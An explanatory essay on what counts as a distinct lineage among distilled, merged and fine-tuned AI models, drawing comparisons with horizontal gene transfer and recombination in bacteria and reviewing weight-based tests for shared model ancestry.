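# What counts as a distinct lineage when AI models are distilled, merged and fine-tuned

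## How AI models and bacteria inherit from several sources

Developers make most new AI models out of older ones. They train an existing model further, average several models into one, or train a model on text that another model generated. Hugging Face, the largest public repository, had passed three million models by 2026. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) describes the models in such repositories as mostly derivatives of a few originals. A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants, and these practices make it hard to say where one lineage ends and the next begins. Biologists face the same difficulty with bacteria, which multiply by dividing but also take up genes from other bacteria, and which may not form species.

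DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour, began as those of Qwen2.5-32B, a model from another Chinese company, Alibaba. DeepSeek then trained them further on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek publishes the result on Hugging Face under its own name, with the tag "qwen2". The model could be classed as a descendant of Qwen2.5-32B, of DeepSeek-R1, or of both.

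The starting weights came from Alibaba, but the training text made a large difference. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-32B without any text from R1, using reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that turn out correct. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, that version solved 47.0% of the problems per attempt, while the version trained on R1's text solved 72.6%. Both started from the same weights, but they differed in training method as well as data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of R1's text.

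The ancestry is more mixed further back. About 600,000 of the examples came from an intermediate state of R1, and the researchers kept only correct answers. The other 200,000 or so came from the data pipeline of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. R1's own base model was trained on web pages that contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and Guo and colleagues concede that it may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They add that they did not deliberately include such text during the final phase of that training.

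### From random numbers to a base model

A language model is an arithmetic function that takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. The function's adjustable numbers are called weights, and the base model behind R1 has 671 billion of them.

Training from scratch starts with randomly initialized weights, which produce useless predictions. A program then works through a huge body of text. At each position, it compares the predicted probabilities with the token that comes next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The text for R1's base model contained 14.8 trillion tokens. The result of this training is a base model, from which developers can derive other models in several ways.

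### What each method copies

Fine-tuning continues the same process on new data. The developer copies all of the parent's weights, and the new training changes them. Ancestry would be simple if developers only fine-tuned models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a "model tree" for this case, with a pretrained model at the root and exactly one parent for every other model. The definition also assumes that no intermediate generation is missing from the record, which seems optimistic for models that companies develop in private.

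A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) leaves the parent's weights frozen and adds a small set of new ones. Gilestro compares the base to a shared textbook and the adapter to one specialist's margin notes. Where the parent has a square grid of weights $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted model uses

$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 16$, the developer trains 131,072 new numbers and leaves 16.8 million old ones alone. The adapter file contains no copied weights at all, yet it is useless without the base, or at least a close relative of the base, to add it to.

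Quantization stores each weight with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. The result is an approximate copy that contains nothing new. Quantized copies can make a family look much bigger than it is. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members over five generations. Of the IBM model's eighteen direct children, thirteen were quantizations and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own.

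Pruning deletes weights that contribute little and copies the rest. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes an odder variant in connection with the "lottery ticket hypothesis", which holds that a large network contains sparse subnetworks that match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone from their original initialization. In this variant, a developer copies the random starting weights and the list of connections to keep, but none of the values that the first round of training produced.

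Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest merge is an average,

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B,$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the parents' weights and $\lambda$ sets the share of each. If the parents are fine-tunes of one base $\theta_0$ for different tasks, engineers often work with the changes instead. They compute $\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$ for each parent $t$ and add the scaled sum back to the base, giving $\theta_0 + \alpha \sum_t \tau_t$. This can produce a single model with the skills of several, and Crisostomi puts its success down partly to the shared starting point.

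Plain averaging usually ruins models that began from different random weights, even if they have the same design and do the same job, because the neurons in a layer (its small computing units) have no natural order. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing connections doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of ten neurons has $10!$ equivalent orderings, about 3.6 million, and real layers have thousands of neurons. If neuron 1 responds to digits and neuron 2 to French in one model, and the reverse is true in the other, the averaged model has two neurons that each respond weakly to both. Algorithms that reorder one model's neurons to match the other's can repair some of this damage.

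A merged model has at least two parents, so a single merge turns a family tree into a network. Laufer and colleagues excluded merges from their study of family resemblance for that reason, and found them considerably rarer than other kinds of derivation. However, merges make up roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard, according to Crisostomi.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. No weights pass between them. The outputs can be plain text, as in DeepSeek's case. For closer imitation, the student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which can be computed over existing text without the teacher writing anything. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) describes training a smaller model this way on both the teacher's own translations and existing text.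 In each case, the student learned to match the teacher on the teacher's 20 most likely tokens at each position. Matching probabilities normally requires both models to cut text into the same tokens. Training on plain text doesn't require this, and DeepSeek used its 800,000 examples on six different models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family.

Inheritance through data is any influence of one model on another that passes through training data rather than copied weights. Distillation is the deliberate form of it. The OpenAI answers on the web pages are another example, though nobody intended OpenAI's models to be teachers.

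### How bacteria inherit

A bacterium reproduces by copying its DNA and splitting in two, and the daughters are clones apart from copying errors. Bacteria also take in DNA from cells that are not their parents, which biologists call horizontal gene transfer, so their ancestry is not a simple tree as it would be if they inherited DNA only through division. They may take up DNA released by a dead cell, or receive it from a virus that accidentally packaged some of its last host's genes. The DNA may also arrive on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that replicates separately from the chromosome and often passes between cells on contact.

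Whether bacteria can take up DNA from distant relatives depends on how the DNA is incorporated. In homologous recombination, the cell replaces a stretch of its own DNA with a similar stretch from outside. This requires a run of nearly identical sequence to start, so it happens more readily between close relatives, as Pardo-De la Hoz, Haughland and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rapid Radiations Outweigh Reticulations During the Evolution of a 750-Million-Year-Old Lineage*. It affects both core genes, which nearly all members of a group carry, and accessory genes, which only some carry. Nonhomologous recombination can join DNA from distant relatives and typically brings in accessory genes. A plasmid does not need to join the chromosome. In *Fuzzy species revisited*, Hanage (2013) uses the term "plug and play" to describe how genes that suit a narrow niche circulate among several bacterial species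 as a result.

Core genes also move between species. Hanage gives the example of *Neisseria meningitidis* and *Neisseria lactamica*, which both live in the human nose and throat. Some strains have mosaic genomes, with stretches typical of each species. Their relative the gonococcus mostly lives on a different mucous membrane, has fewer chances to exchange DNA with them, and remains clearly distinct. Hanage argues against contaminated samples, in which two species can look like one hybrid, as the explanation for the mosaics, because contamination should occur at random and the mosaics are concentrated in particular groups of strains.

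Gene transfer complicates the family tree because each gene can have its own history, so trees built from different genes may contradict each other. Conflicting trees can also arise without transfer, when species split in quick succession and old gene variants end up unevenly distributed among them. Pardo-De la Hoz and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in *Nostoc*, a genus of photosynthetic bacteria, using 1,519 gene trees from 151 genomes. They compared how the gene trees arranged the genomes in groups of four. Up to 73.8% of these groups fitted a branching tree with unevenly sorted variants, and 26.2% fitted a network with exchange between branches. A tree is therefore a decent approximation of the history of *Nostoc*, but it leaves part of that history out.

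### The correspondence and where it fails

Merging models resembles homologous recombination in bacteria. Both combine similar material, and both depend on corresponding parts still aligning, whether those parts are stretches of DNA or neurons. Distillation resembles acquiring a plasmid, because it can give a new ability to a recipient that shares no recent ancestor with the donor. For example, both Qwen and Llama models were trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1.

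Gilestro, who has worked out a much fuller set of correspondences between population genetics and AI, agrees about merging but counts training on a parent's output as asexual reproduction. The disagreement comes mostly from considering different cases. In Gilestro's basic model, a child learns everything from samples of one parent's output, sometimes with real data mixed in. Asexual reproduction seems right for a student that starts from random weights, since the teacher is its only parent. DeepSeek's student already had a full set of weights from Alibaba before it was trained on R1's text, and transfer from outside is a better description for such a model.

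The biggest weakness of the comparison may be that people choose what passes between AI models. Developers decide which teacher to use, which answers to keep and which models to merge, whereas nobody decides which plasmid a soil bacterium picks up. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) likens repeated merging to artificial selection, in which a breeder picks the pairs. The effect is visible in public models, where Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of one parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes should produce the opposite result, because two sets of changes separate the siblings and only one separates each sibling from the parent. The study compared the descriptive data that accompany each model (licence, language, task and so on) and not the weights, so the finding is about how people adapt and label models.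 It still means that two models can be alike because their makers wanted the same thing.

Weights also aren't divided into discrete units like genes, which have a beginning and an end and can move whole. A skill is usually spread over many weights that serve other skills too. Averaging models dilutes it, because a change that only one of $N$ parents carries shrinks to $1/N$ of its size. Gilestro connects this with Fleeming Jenkin's objection to Darwin that if offspring were simply averages of their parents, any rare improvement would disappear within generations. In one of Gilestro's tests, on hard tasks with a 7-billion-weight model, the average of three specialists scored 0.41, no better than the best single specialist, while keeping the three separate and sending each question to the right one scored 0.50.

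The comparison with bacteria fits distillation even less well. A plasmid enters its new host with its DNA sequence intact, so a biologist can find that sequence there. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model contains none of R1's weights. Training changed the Qwen model's existing weights so that it produced text more like R1's.

### Why the count matters

One hopeful argument about advanced AI is that many capable systems will balance each other, because the rest can notice and oppose whatever one of them does wrong. The argument only works if the systems can be counted, and the count for DeepSeek's six distilled models depends on the criterion. There are six by separate sets of weights, since they all differ in size and none is a fine-tuned copy of another. There are two by the company that trained the base model, and only one by the source of the last round of training data, which was R1 for all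 six. If R1's text carried a flaw, all six might have it, and they would be poor checks on each other for that flaw.

Four views of what makes a lineage distinct are available, each with a biological and an AI form:

- A lineage is everything that goes back through copied weights to one initialization, as a bacterial clone goes back to one cell, which makes DeepSeek's model a Qwen.
- A lineage is a group whose members can exchange parts with each other and hardly at all with outsiders, so that for AI models the test is whether a merge works.
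- A lineage is a cluster of models that are more similar to each other than to the rest, much as bacteriologists commonly place two genomes in one species if their shared genes match at 95% or more of their letters.
- A lineage is whatever grouping serves the purpose at hand, and someone enforcing a licence and someone worried about shared mistakes may both be right to count differently.

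## Lineage as descent of weights

Under the simplest of the four views, two models belong to one lineage if and only if their weights descend from the same initialization, the random numbers from which training starts. The models' abilities, publishers and training text make no difference. The view is attractive because ancestry is a fact about the past that researchers can usually establish from the weights.

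### Exclusive groups in bacteria

Because bacteria transfer genes to one another, biologists would recognize hardly any groups of bacteria if they required each group to appear in the family tree of every gene. Wright and Baum (2018), in *Exclusivity offers a sound yet practical species criterion for bacteria*, propose a weaker condition. A group is exclusive if its members are, on average across the genome, more closely related to each other than to any outsider, though the trees of individual genes may differ.

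They measured relatedness on the core genes. For each gene they built a tree and added up the branch lengths between every two genomes, and then they averaged over the genes to get one distance $d(i,j)$ per pair. The exclusivity score of a group $G$ is

$$\min_{i \in G,\; j \notin G} d(i,j) \;-\; \max_{i,\,j \in G} d(i,j),$$

the shortest distance from any member to any outsider, minus the longest distance between two members. The group is exclusive if the score is positive. This is still demanding, because a single outsider that sits close to a single member spoils the group.

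Their main test case was 701 genomes from the Streptomycetaceae, a family of bacteria known for making antibiotics. Gene content varies so much in this family that two members could share as little as 12.3% of their genes, and the average branch of the family tree needed about 608 gene gains and 188 losses. Wright and Baum built one tree from which genes each genome carried, then used the core genes as separate evidence to test whether its groups were exclusive. Of 699 groups, 358 (51%) were. In 1,586 genomes of another genus, *Bacillus*, the share was only 28%, mainly because the collection held many near-identical strains. These results suggest that gene transfer obscures descent in these bacteria but does not erase it.

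Wright and Baum found no level at which an exclusive group becomes a species. Exclusivity declined gradually as groups became broader, whereas one earlier hypothesis had predicted that it would be absent within species and appear at the species level. They conclude that the groups are real but the rank of species is a convention, and that nobody should use species counts to measure diversity.

Lineages are easier to count among AI models than among bacteria. All bacteria share ancestors if one goes back far enough, so their groups nest inside each other and there is no natural level at which to count them. Two base models that began from separate random initializations have no common ancestor in their weights, so one would count lineages of models by counting initializations.

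### Testing for a shared initialization

Developers rarely publish their models' initial weights, and training changes all of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless presents a way to test whether two models started from the same initial weights, using only their final weights.

They write a finished model as $\theta_1 = A_1(\theta_1^0)$, where $\theta_1^0$ is the initialization and $A_1$ stands for everything the developer then did to it, including the choice and order of the data. Only the initialization is treated as random. The null hypothesis is that two models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are statistically independent, which follows if their developers drew the starting weights independently. The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a similarity at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true.

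Computing that probability seems to require knowing how similar unrelated models tend to be, and nobody can afford to retrain a large model a hundred times to find out. Zhu and colleagues get around this because neurons have no natural order:

1. Random initialization treats all the neurons in a layer alike, so every ordering of the starting neurons is equally probable.
2. Standard training methods treat them alike too. Shuffling the neurons and then training gives the same result as training and then shuffling.
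3. A finished model with its neurons shuffled was therefore exactly as likely to come out of training as the real one. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable, and making one requires no training.
4. The tester compares $\theta_2$ with the real $\theta_1$ and with $T$ shuffled copies of it. If the models are unrelated, the real ordering has no advantage over the shuffled ones. If one model descends from the other, neuron 17 in one still resembles neuron 17 in the other, and the real ordering wins.

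Leaving ties aside, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled copies more similar to } \theta_2 \text{ than the real } \theta_1 \text{ is}}{T+1}.$$

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The guarantee against false alarms holds whatever data either model was trained on and however $\theta_2$ was produced, so a company can test a rival's model without trusting the rival.

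A shortcut gives much smaller p-values. The tester pairs each neuron in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, one to one, and checks whether the pairing follows the original numbering. For unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle, which has well-known statistics. Zhu and colleagues did this for each of a model's 32 layers and combined the results.

They tried it on 21 public models with the design of Meta's Llama-7B. These make 210 pairs, of which 69 are related according to public documentation. For all 69, the p-value was below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$, roughly the smallest number that the software could store. For the other 141, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for unrelated models. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model at the end of a chain of fine-tunes that starts from Llama 2. The test still clearly linked it to Llama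 2, even though developers had trained the weights on another 750 billion tokens over the whole chain, 37.5% of the amount used to train Llama 2.

The researchers also compared the models' outputs and found them a poor guide to ancestry. CodeLlama, a programming model that Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-token probabilities than two independently trained models did. Zhu and colleagues also checked whether similar training could make unrelated models look related. They trained two models with the same design on the same dataset, changing only the initialization and the order of the data. Four tests at four points in training gave sixteen p-values, and only one was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

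The method also works on models whose makers haven't documented them. Miqu-70B, which leaked from the French company Mistral, was built on Meta's weights. Compared with Meta's Llama 2-70B, it gave a p-value too small for the computer to store, while two unrelated models of the same size gave 0.571 and 0.539.

### Tracing layers, and disguising them

A thief could easily defeat the test by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning, which changes their positions without changing how the model works. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version to handle this. The feed-forward part of each layer contains two matrices called "gate" and "up", and anyone who shuffles the rows of one apparently has to shuffle the other identically to keep the model working. The tester matches neurons between the two models using the gate signals, then again using the up signals. If the models are related, both pairings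 recover the same shuffle. Otherwise, the two pairings are unrelated to each other. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its values on the 141 unrelated model pairs were again spread evenly.

Comparing weights layer by layer can also trace descent between models of different sizes. Meta had announced that it made Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of the small models with every layer of the large one and identified which layers Meta had kept. In the 3B model's first layer, the 8,192 remaining neurons were spread throughout the original 14,336. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, found that the 1B model's 16 layers come from the first six layers of the original, then every third layer, then the last two.

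Zhang and Goldstein also offer a reason why traces of ancestry last so long. Many changes to a model's weights, such as certain rotations of its internal coordinates, leave its output unchanged. Training adjusts weights to improve output, so it shouldn't move them in those directions, and the coordinates set at initialization should last. The argument is exact only for some training methods. It doesn't quite fit Adam, the most common one, but in practice the traces have lasted through trillions of tokens of further training.

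Their test uses the embedding table, in which each token has a row of $n$ numbers. They compute the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's and measure how close it comes to a mere reordering of columns. The measure, $c$, is typically small for a random rotation and grows in proportion to $n$ for related models. The p-value is then roughly

$$\ln p \approx \ln(n!) - \frac{c^2}{2},$$

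where $n!$ corrects for having searched through all possible reorderings. In one experiment $n$ was 896 and $c$ was 325.9. The two terms are about 5,200 and 53,100, which gives a p-value of about $10^{-20{,}806}$. The exponent shouldn't be taken literally, because the derivation treats one table as pure random noise and trained tables aren't. But it would take a very large error in the derivation to matter.

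In that experiment, Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embedding table of a small Qwen model, switched to a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and trained a new table starting from zeros. The test detected no relationship after 1.6 billion tokens of training, but the relationship was clear after 3.3 billion because the new table had adapted to the old layers around it.

A further experiment addresses the claim that initialization is what counts. It used four small models, trained with two random seeds and two datasets. The test linked the models that shared a seed, even across datasets, but not those that shared only data.

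On LeaFBench, a benchmark for identifying related models, their test classified every case correctly, and two older methods scored above 99%. Deliberate disguise is harder to deal with:

- Shuffling and rescaling the weights defeats direct comparison. *FNF*, short for functional network fingerprint, is one answer: *FNF* (2026) describes experiments in which a fingerprint based on how the network functions still revealed shared origin after both changes.
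- Adding random noise is a poor disguise. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embedding weights themselves, two models fell to near guessing on a multiple-choice test, while the trace of their origin stayed above 99% of its maximum.
- More elaborate combinations of rotations might elude the embedding test, as its designers concede. Zhu and colleagues likewise found transformations that evade an older weight-based method.

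Some researchers look for marks that a disguise is less likely to affect. *AttnDiff* (2026) changes one word of a prompt so that the text contradicts itself, then records how the model's attention (its weighting of the other tokens) shifts. Models cluster by ancestry in these records too. But all of these methods need access to a model's internals. Outsiders have only the output of a model that a company keeps on its own servers, and Zhang and Goldstein point out that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts.

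### The Pangu dispute

In 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE as its own development. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative subnetworks and uses only a few for each token. That July a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of making the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, which means copying an ordinary model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts design and training further.

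The evidence comes from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025). The attention part of every layer has query, key, value and output matrices. The group computed the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, a measure of their spread, which gave four curves per model with one point per layer. They then rescaled the curves and correlated them between models. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927, while most other pairs among the twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Their curves for the feed-forward matrices also matched closely. The method also detected known derivations, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its own models.

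Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied that it had made the model by further training another company's model, and said it had complied with the licences of the open-source code it used. Borrowed code would not by itself make the weights similar, though a borrowed design and training recipe might.

That possibility is the weak point in the case. Unrelated models do not score near zero, and pairs within the Qwen family reach about 0.9, so a correlation of 0.927 is less surprising than it would otherwise be. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to be alike, so the points carry less information than the same number of independent points would. Yoon and colleagues call the probability of such a match arising independently "extremely low" but do not calculate it. They needed a control pair of models with the same design and recipe but different initializations,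 like the pair that Zhu and colleagues trained.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared pairs of unrelated models with pairs of different-sized models from one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which share a design and training recipe. On the fingerprint used against Pangu, the two kinds of pair overlapped noticeably. The paper's own measure, the overall size of the weights in each layer, separated them better. Because weights average close to zero, their size is nearly the same as their spread, which the earlier fingerprint measured, so the main change was to include the feed-forward matrices. The profile of weights across layers thus seems to reflect how a developer trains models as well as which weights the developer started from.

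Considerable evidence still supports the accusation. The fingerprint scored 99.6% on LeaFBench, and Huawei would have had to match Alibaba's recipe remarkably well to get such similar curves in both halves of every layer. The match needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove copying. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in a wider comparison of 25 models. They list it as "of unclear origin" and write that their method is not designed for direct accusations.

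Even if similarity proved conclusively that two models were related, it couldn't show which came from the other, or whether both came from a third, because similarity is symmetric. In Pangu's case, the release dates would settle the direction of descent, since Qwen2.5-14B came out first.

### Family trees from declared parents

Weight tests cover dozens of models at a time, so the best source for the whole population is what developers declare. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees of Hugging Face models from tags in which an uploader names the parent model, and some of the trees are nearly 40 generations deep. The trees depend on accurate tags, and an upcycled model whose maker didn't name its parent would appear as a new root.

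The trees also show how loosely a model's visible traits follow its descent. Across about 320,000 parent-child pairs, the licence changed in 15% of cases and the stated task in 23%. The changes mostly ran in one direction, for instance from restrictive licences to permissive ones, which helps to explain why siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. This finding is no objection to defining lineage by descent, since it concerns the models' descriptions and not their weights. Two fine-tunes with identical descriptions could have very different weights, and vice versa.

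The comparison also left out merges. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes popular enough, nearly all the models on Hugging Face may end up connected in a single network.

### Several ancestors in one model

Most merges do not undermine the idea of separate lineages. Averaging weights rarely works unless the parents share a base model, so a typical merge and its parents all descend from the same initialization. Such a merge rejoins branches of a single lineage.

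Defining lineage by descent of weights becomes difficult when parts of one model have different origins. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid whose developers took only some components from Mistral-7B. Zhu and colleagues tested the components one by one. In the first layer, the query and value matrices gave p-values of about $10^{-189}$ and $10^{-114}$, so both almost certainly came from Mistral. The gate and up matrices gave 0.517 and 0.716, which show no sign of kinship, so the model as a whole has more than one initialization.

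Such models make lineages hard to count as well as to name. Sorting models into separate lineages requires that if X is kin to M and M is kin to Y, then X is kin to Y. Suppose a developer builds M with half its layers from X and half from Y, where X and Y began from different random numbers. M is kin to both, but X and Y are not kin to each other, so the three cannot be divided into lineages such that models share a lineage exactly when they share an ancestor. Zhang and Goldstein found that their 25 models met this requirement, so the problem is still uncommon.

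A defender of the view can reply as Wright and Baum do for bacteria, and classify a model by the average over all its weights. A model with 90% of its weights from Mistral would then be a Mistral. This works for lopsided cases, but an evenly split model has no majority, and any cut-off in between is a convention of the kind that the appeal to initialization was meant to avoid. The other reply is to assign a lineage to each layer or matrix instead of to the whole model. This is accurate, and the tests can do it, but it no longer gives a count of models.

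The view also gives little help in distinguishing models within a family. Every descendant of Llama 2 belongs to one lineage, however much its developers have changed it. Anyone who wants to divide the family further faces the problem that Wright and Baum had with species, because the branches nest and no level stands out. The tests cannot yet reliably reconstruct the branches either. Zhu and colleagues' test cannot distinguish a parent and child from two siblings, and Zhang and Goldstein's cannot determine which of two relatives is closer to a third.

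### Distilled copies

The most serious objection concerns distillation. Zhu and colleagues state that a student counts as independent of its teacher if the two began from different random weights. By this standard, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model is independent of DeepSeek-R1, even though it was trained on text that R1 generated.

The test treats the student and its teacher as independent, even though the student's weights plainly depend on text the teacher generated. Shuffling the teacher's neurons would not have changed that text, so the text contains no information about their order, which is what the test detects. No refinement of the test would help, and even a student whose outputs were identical to its teacher's would be classed as unrelated.

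The boundary between copying and imitating is also less sharp than the definition implies. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced the feed-forward part of one layer with a new part that started from random weights. They trained the new part to reproduce the old part's output, and repeated this separately for each of the 32 layers. None of the new weights descended from Llama 2, but the shuffle-proof test linked every replacement to it, with a value of about $10^{-26}$ in the weakest case. The embedding table that Zhang and Goldstein regrew from zeros behaved the same way. It seems that imitating a model's internal signals can produce a positive test for ancestry, while imitating its text does not. A developer who replaced every part in turn might therefore end up with a model that contained no weight from the original initialization but still tested as its descendant.

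Defenders of the view can accept all this. If influence through text were enough to make models related, nearly every recent model would be related to every other, since they all learn from a web full of AI-generated writing, and the word "lineage" would be useless. Descent of weights at least gives a definite answer for most models, and an outsider with the weights can check it. It is the right test for whether a company built its model on another's weights, but it may not be the right test for whether two models will fail in the same way, because a model can pick up a flaw from text that another model wrote.

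## Lineage as a group that can exchange parts

Another way to separate lineages is by which models can still exchange parts with each other, regardless of how their weights descended. Zoologists often use the similar biological species concept, which defines a species as a group whose members exchange genes with each other and little with outsiders. Horses and donkeys are separate species because mules are almost always sterile, no matter how recently the two had a common ancestor.

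The concept may apply to bacteria even though they need no partner to reproduce, because homologous recombination, which swaps in similar DNA from another cell, can partly serve the same purpose as sex. A bacterial species then ends where recombination becomes rare. *What Is Speciation?* suggests that bacteria may fit the concept better than biologists had thought, and that animals, plants and fungi may fit it worse, because genes cross their species borders too.

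### Why recombination fades with distance

Homologous recombination starts at a short run of letters that is identical in both genomes, as *Speciation of Genes and Genomes* explains. Experiments put the minimum length between 25 and 90 letters, depending on the species, according to Diop, Torrance and colleagues (2022), in *Gene flow and introgression are pervasive forces*. If two genomes differ at a fraction $d$ of their letters, and the differences fall at random, the chance that a run of $m$ letters matches exactly is

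$$(1-d)^m \approx e^{-md}.$$

Matching runs therefore become exponentially rarer as genomes diverge. *Whole genome phylogenies reflect the distributions of recombination rates* (Sakoparnig, Field and van Nimwegen, 2021) cites a common rule of thumb that every 1% of divergence roughly halves the rate of successful recombination. At 5% divergence, the rate is about $2^5 = 32$ times lower than between identical genomes.

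| Divergence | Chance that a run of 40 letters matches | Recombination rate if each 1% halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 1/2 |
| 2% | 45% | 1/4 |
| 5% | 13% | 1/32 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1/1,024 |
| 15% | 0.15% | 1/32,768 |

The two columns would agree if the required run were about 69 letters long, which is within the experimental range. A cell's mismatch repair system also limits recombination, because its proteins interfere when the strands don't pair up properly. *Mismatch induced speciation in Salmonella* (Falush, Torpdahl and colleagues, 2006) reports that disabling one of the genes involved raises recombination between *Salmonella* strains 100-fold.

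Real rates vary far more than the halving rule predicts. Sakoparnig and colleagues studied 91 wild strains of *Escherichia coli* from one riverside habitat in Minnesota, along with a laboratory strain. Most *E. coli* strains are within 1–3% of each other, so the rule allows less than a tenfold difference in their recombination rates. To estimate the differences, they counted the positions at which exactly two strains shared a DNA letter that all the others lacked, which indicates that the two are each other's closest relatives at that place in the genome. The counts ranged from 1 to 2,965 among pairs that had any such positions, whereas equal recombination would give every pair a similar number.

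These counts are an indirect measure, since they also depend on how long ago the strains recombined. But something other than DNA similarity evidently affects which strains recombine with each other. Sakoparnig and colleagues suggest shared habitats, shared viruses and natural selection as possible causes. *Differential efficiency in exogenous DNA acquisition among closely related Salmonella strains* describes a similar mismatch between divergence and recombination in *Salmonella*, and attributes it to differences in how easily foreign DNA enters the cells.

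The *E. coli* results make it hard to divide the strains into distinct lineages. The counts vary smoothly, with no gap between frequent and rare partners to mark a natural division. The researchers also estimate that recombination has overwritten each part of the shared genome hundreds of times, and that most pairs of strains share no DNA inherited by cell division from their last common ancestor. Even so, building a tree from whole genomes gives almost the same result each time.

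Sakoparnig and colleagues explain this by building such a tree from 40 human genomes. Humans have no single tree of descent, but the tree still groups people mostly by geographic ancestry, because people have tended to have children with others who lived nearby. If bacterial trees work the same way, they show which strains have exchanged DNA most often rather than which cell divided into which. The researchers acknowledge that this contradicts the prevailing view. If they are right, biologists who classify heavily recombining bacteria by whole-genome trees have been grouping them by how often they exchanged DNA.

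### Whether recombination alone can split a species

Because recombination falls with genetic distance, strains that drift apart would recombine less and then drift further, which could in principle create species by itself. *Modelling bacterial speciation* (Hanage, Spratt and colleagues, 2006) tested this by simulating a million bacteria, each described by its variants of 140 genes. Each generation was drawn at random from the one before, with occasional mutations and occasional copying of a gene from another cell. No variant had an advantage over any other.

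When all cells recombined with each other equally, whether they split into distinct clusters depended on how often they recombined. With no recombination, or about as much recombination as mutation, clusters formed because chance extinctions removed the intermediate strains. With ten times as much recombination as mutation, clusters started to form, but recombination kept pulling them back into the main population.

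The researchers then made recombination fall with distance. Two strains that differed at $D$ of the 140 genes recombined at the rate

$$\rho = \rho_0\, e^{-0.1D},$$

which halves with about every seven additional differences. Lasting clusters now appeared, even though near-identical strains recombined 2.5 times as often as in the run where equal recombination had prevented them. Strains recombined often within clusters and rarely between them, as the biological species concept requires.

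Hanage and colleagues doubt that this is how species arise in nature. In *Bacillus subtilis* and *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, measured recombination falls by at most about 1.5-fold per 1% of divergence, much less steeply than in the simulation. They conclude that something else, such as living in different places or in different ways, has to start the separation, and that declining recombination can then maintain it.

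Falush and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they simulated a much steeper decline in recombination, at least twentyfold per 1% of sequence divergence. A simulated population of 500 remained one species, while one of 1,000 sometimes split into two or three isolated groups, because larger populations contain more diversity. They defend the steep decline by citing laboratory measurements from *Salmonella* that were even steeper. However, their simulated populations were tiny and the genomes only 10,000 letters long, so the result depends on scaling up correctly. The two studies disagree mainly about how quickly recombination falls off, and that rate may differ between kinds of bacteria.

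### Where the borders lie

Diop and colleagues looked for actual borders in more than 30,000 genomes from over 2,600 species. They counted variants whose distribution doesn't fit descent from one common ancestor. Recombination produces such variants, but so does the same mutation occurring twice. To account for repeated mutations, they simulated each species evolving without recombination and compared the real count with the simulated one. They also checked whether variants farther apart on the chromosome were less closely associated, another sign of recombination.

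Only 2.6% of the 227 species with enough genomes looked clonal on both tests, and 12.8% looked clonal on at least one. A species concept based on DNA exchange can therefore cover most bacteria, but not the clonal ones. Sakoparnig and colleagues found that *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, which causes tuberculosis, is mostly if not completely clonal. Its cells exchange so little DNA that the concept would either make every strain a species or not apply at all.

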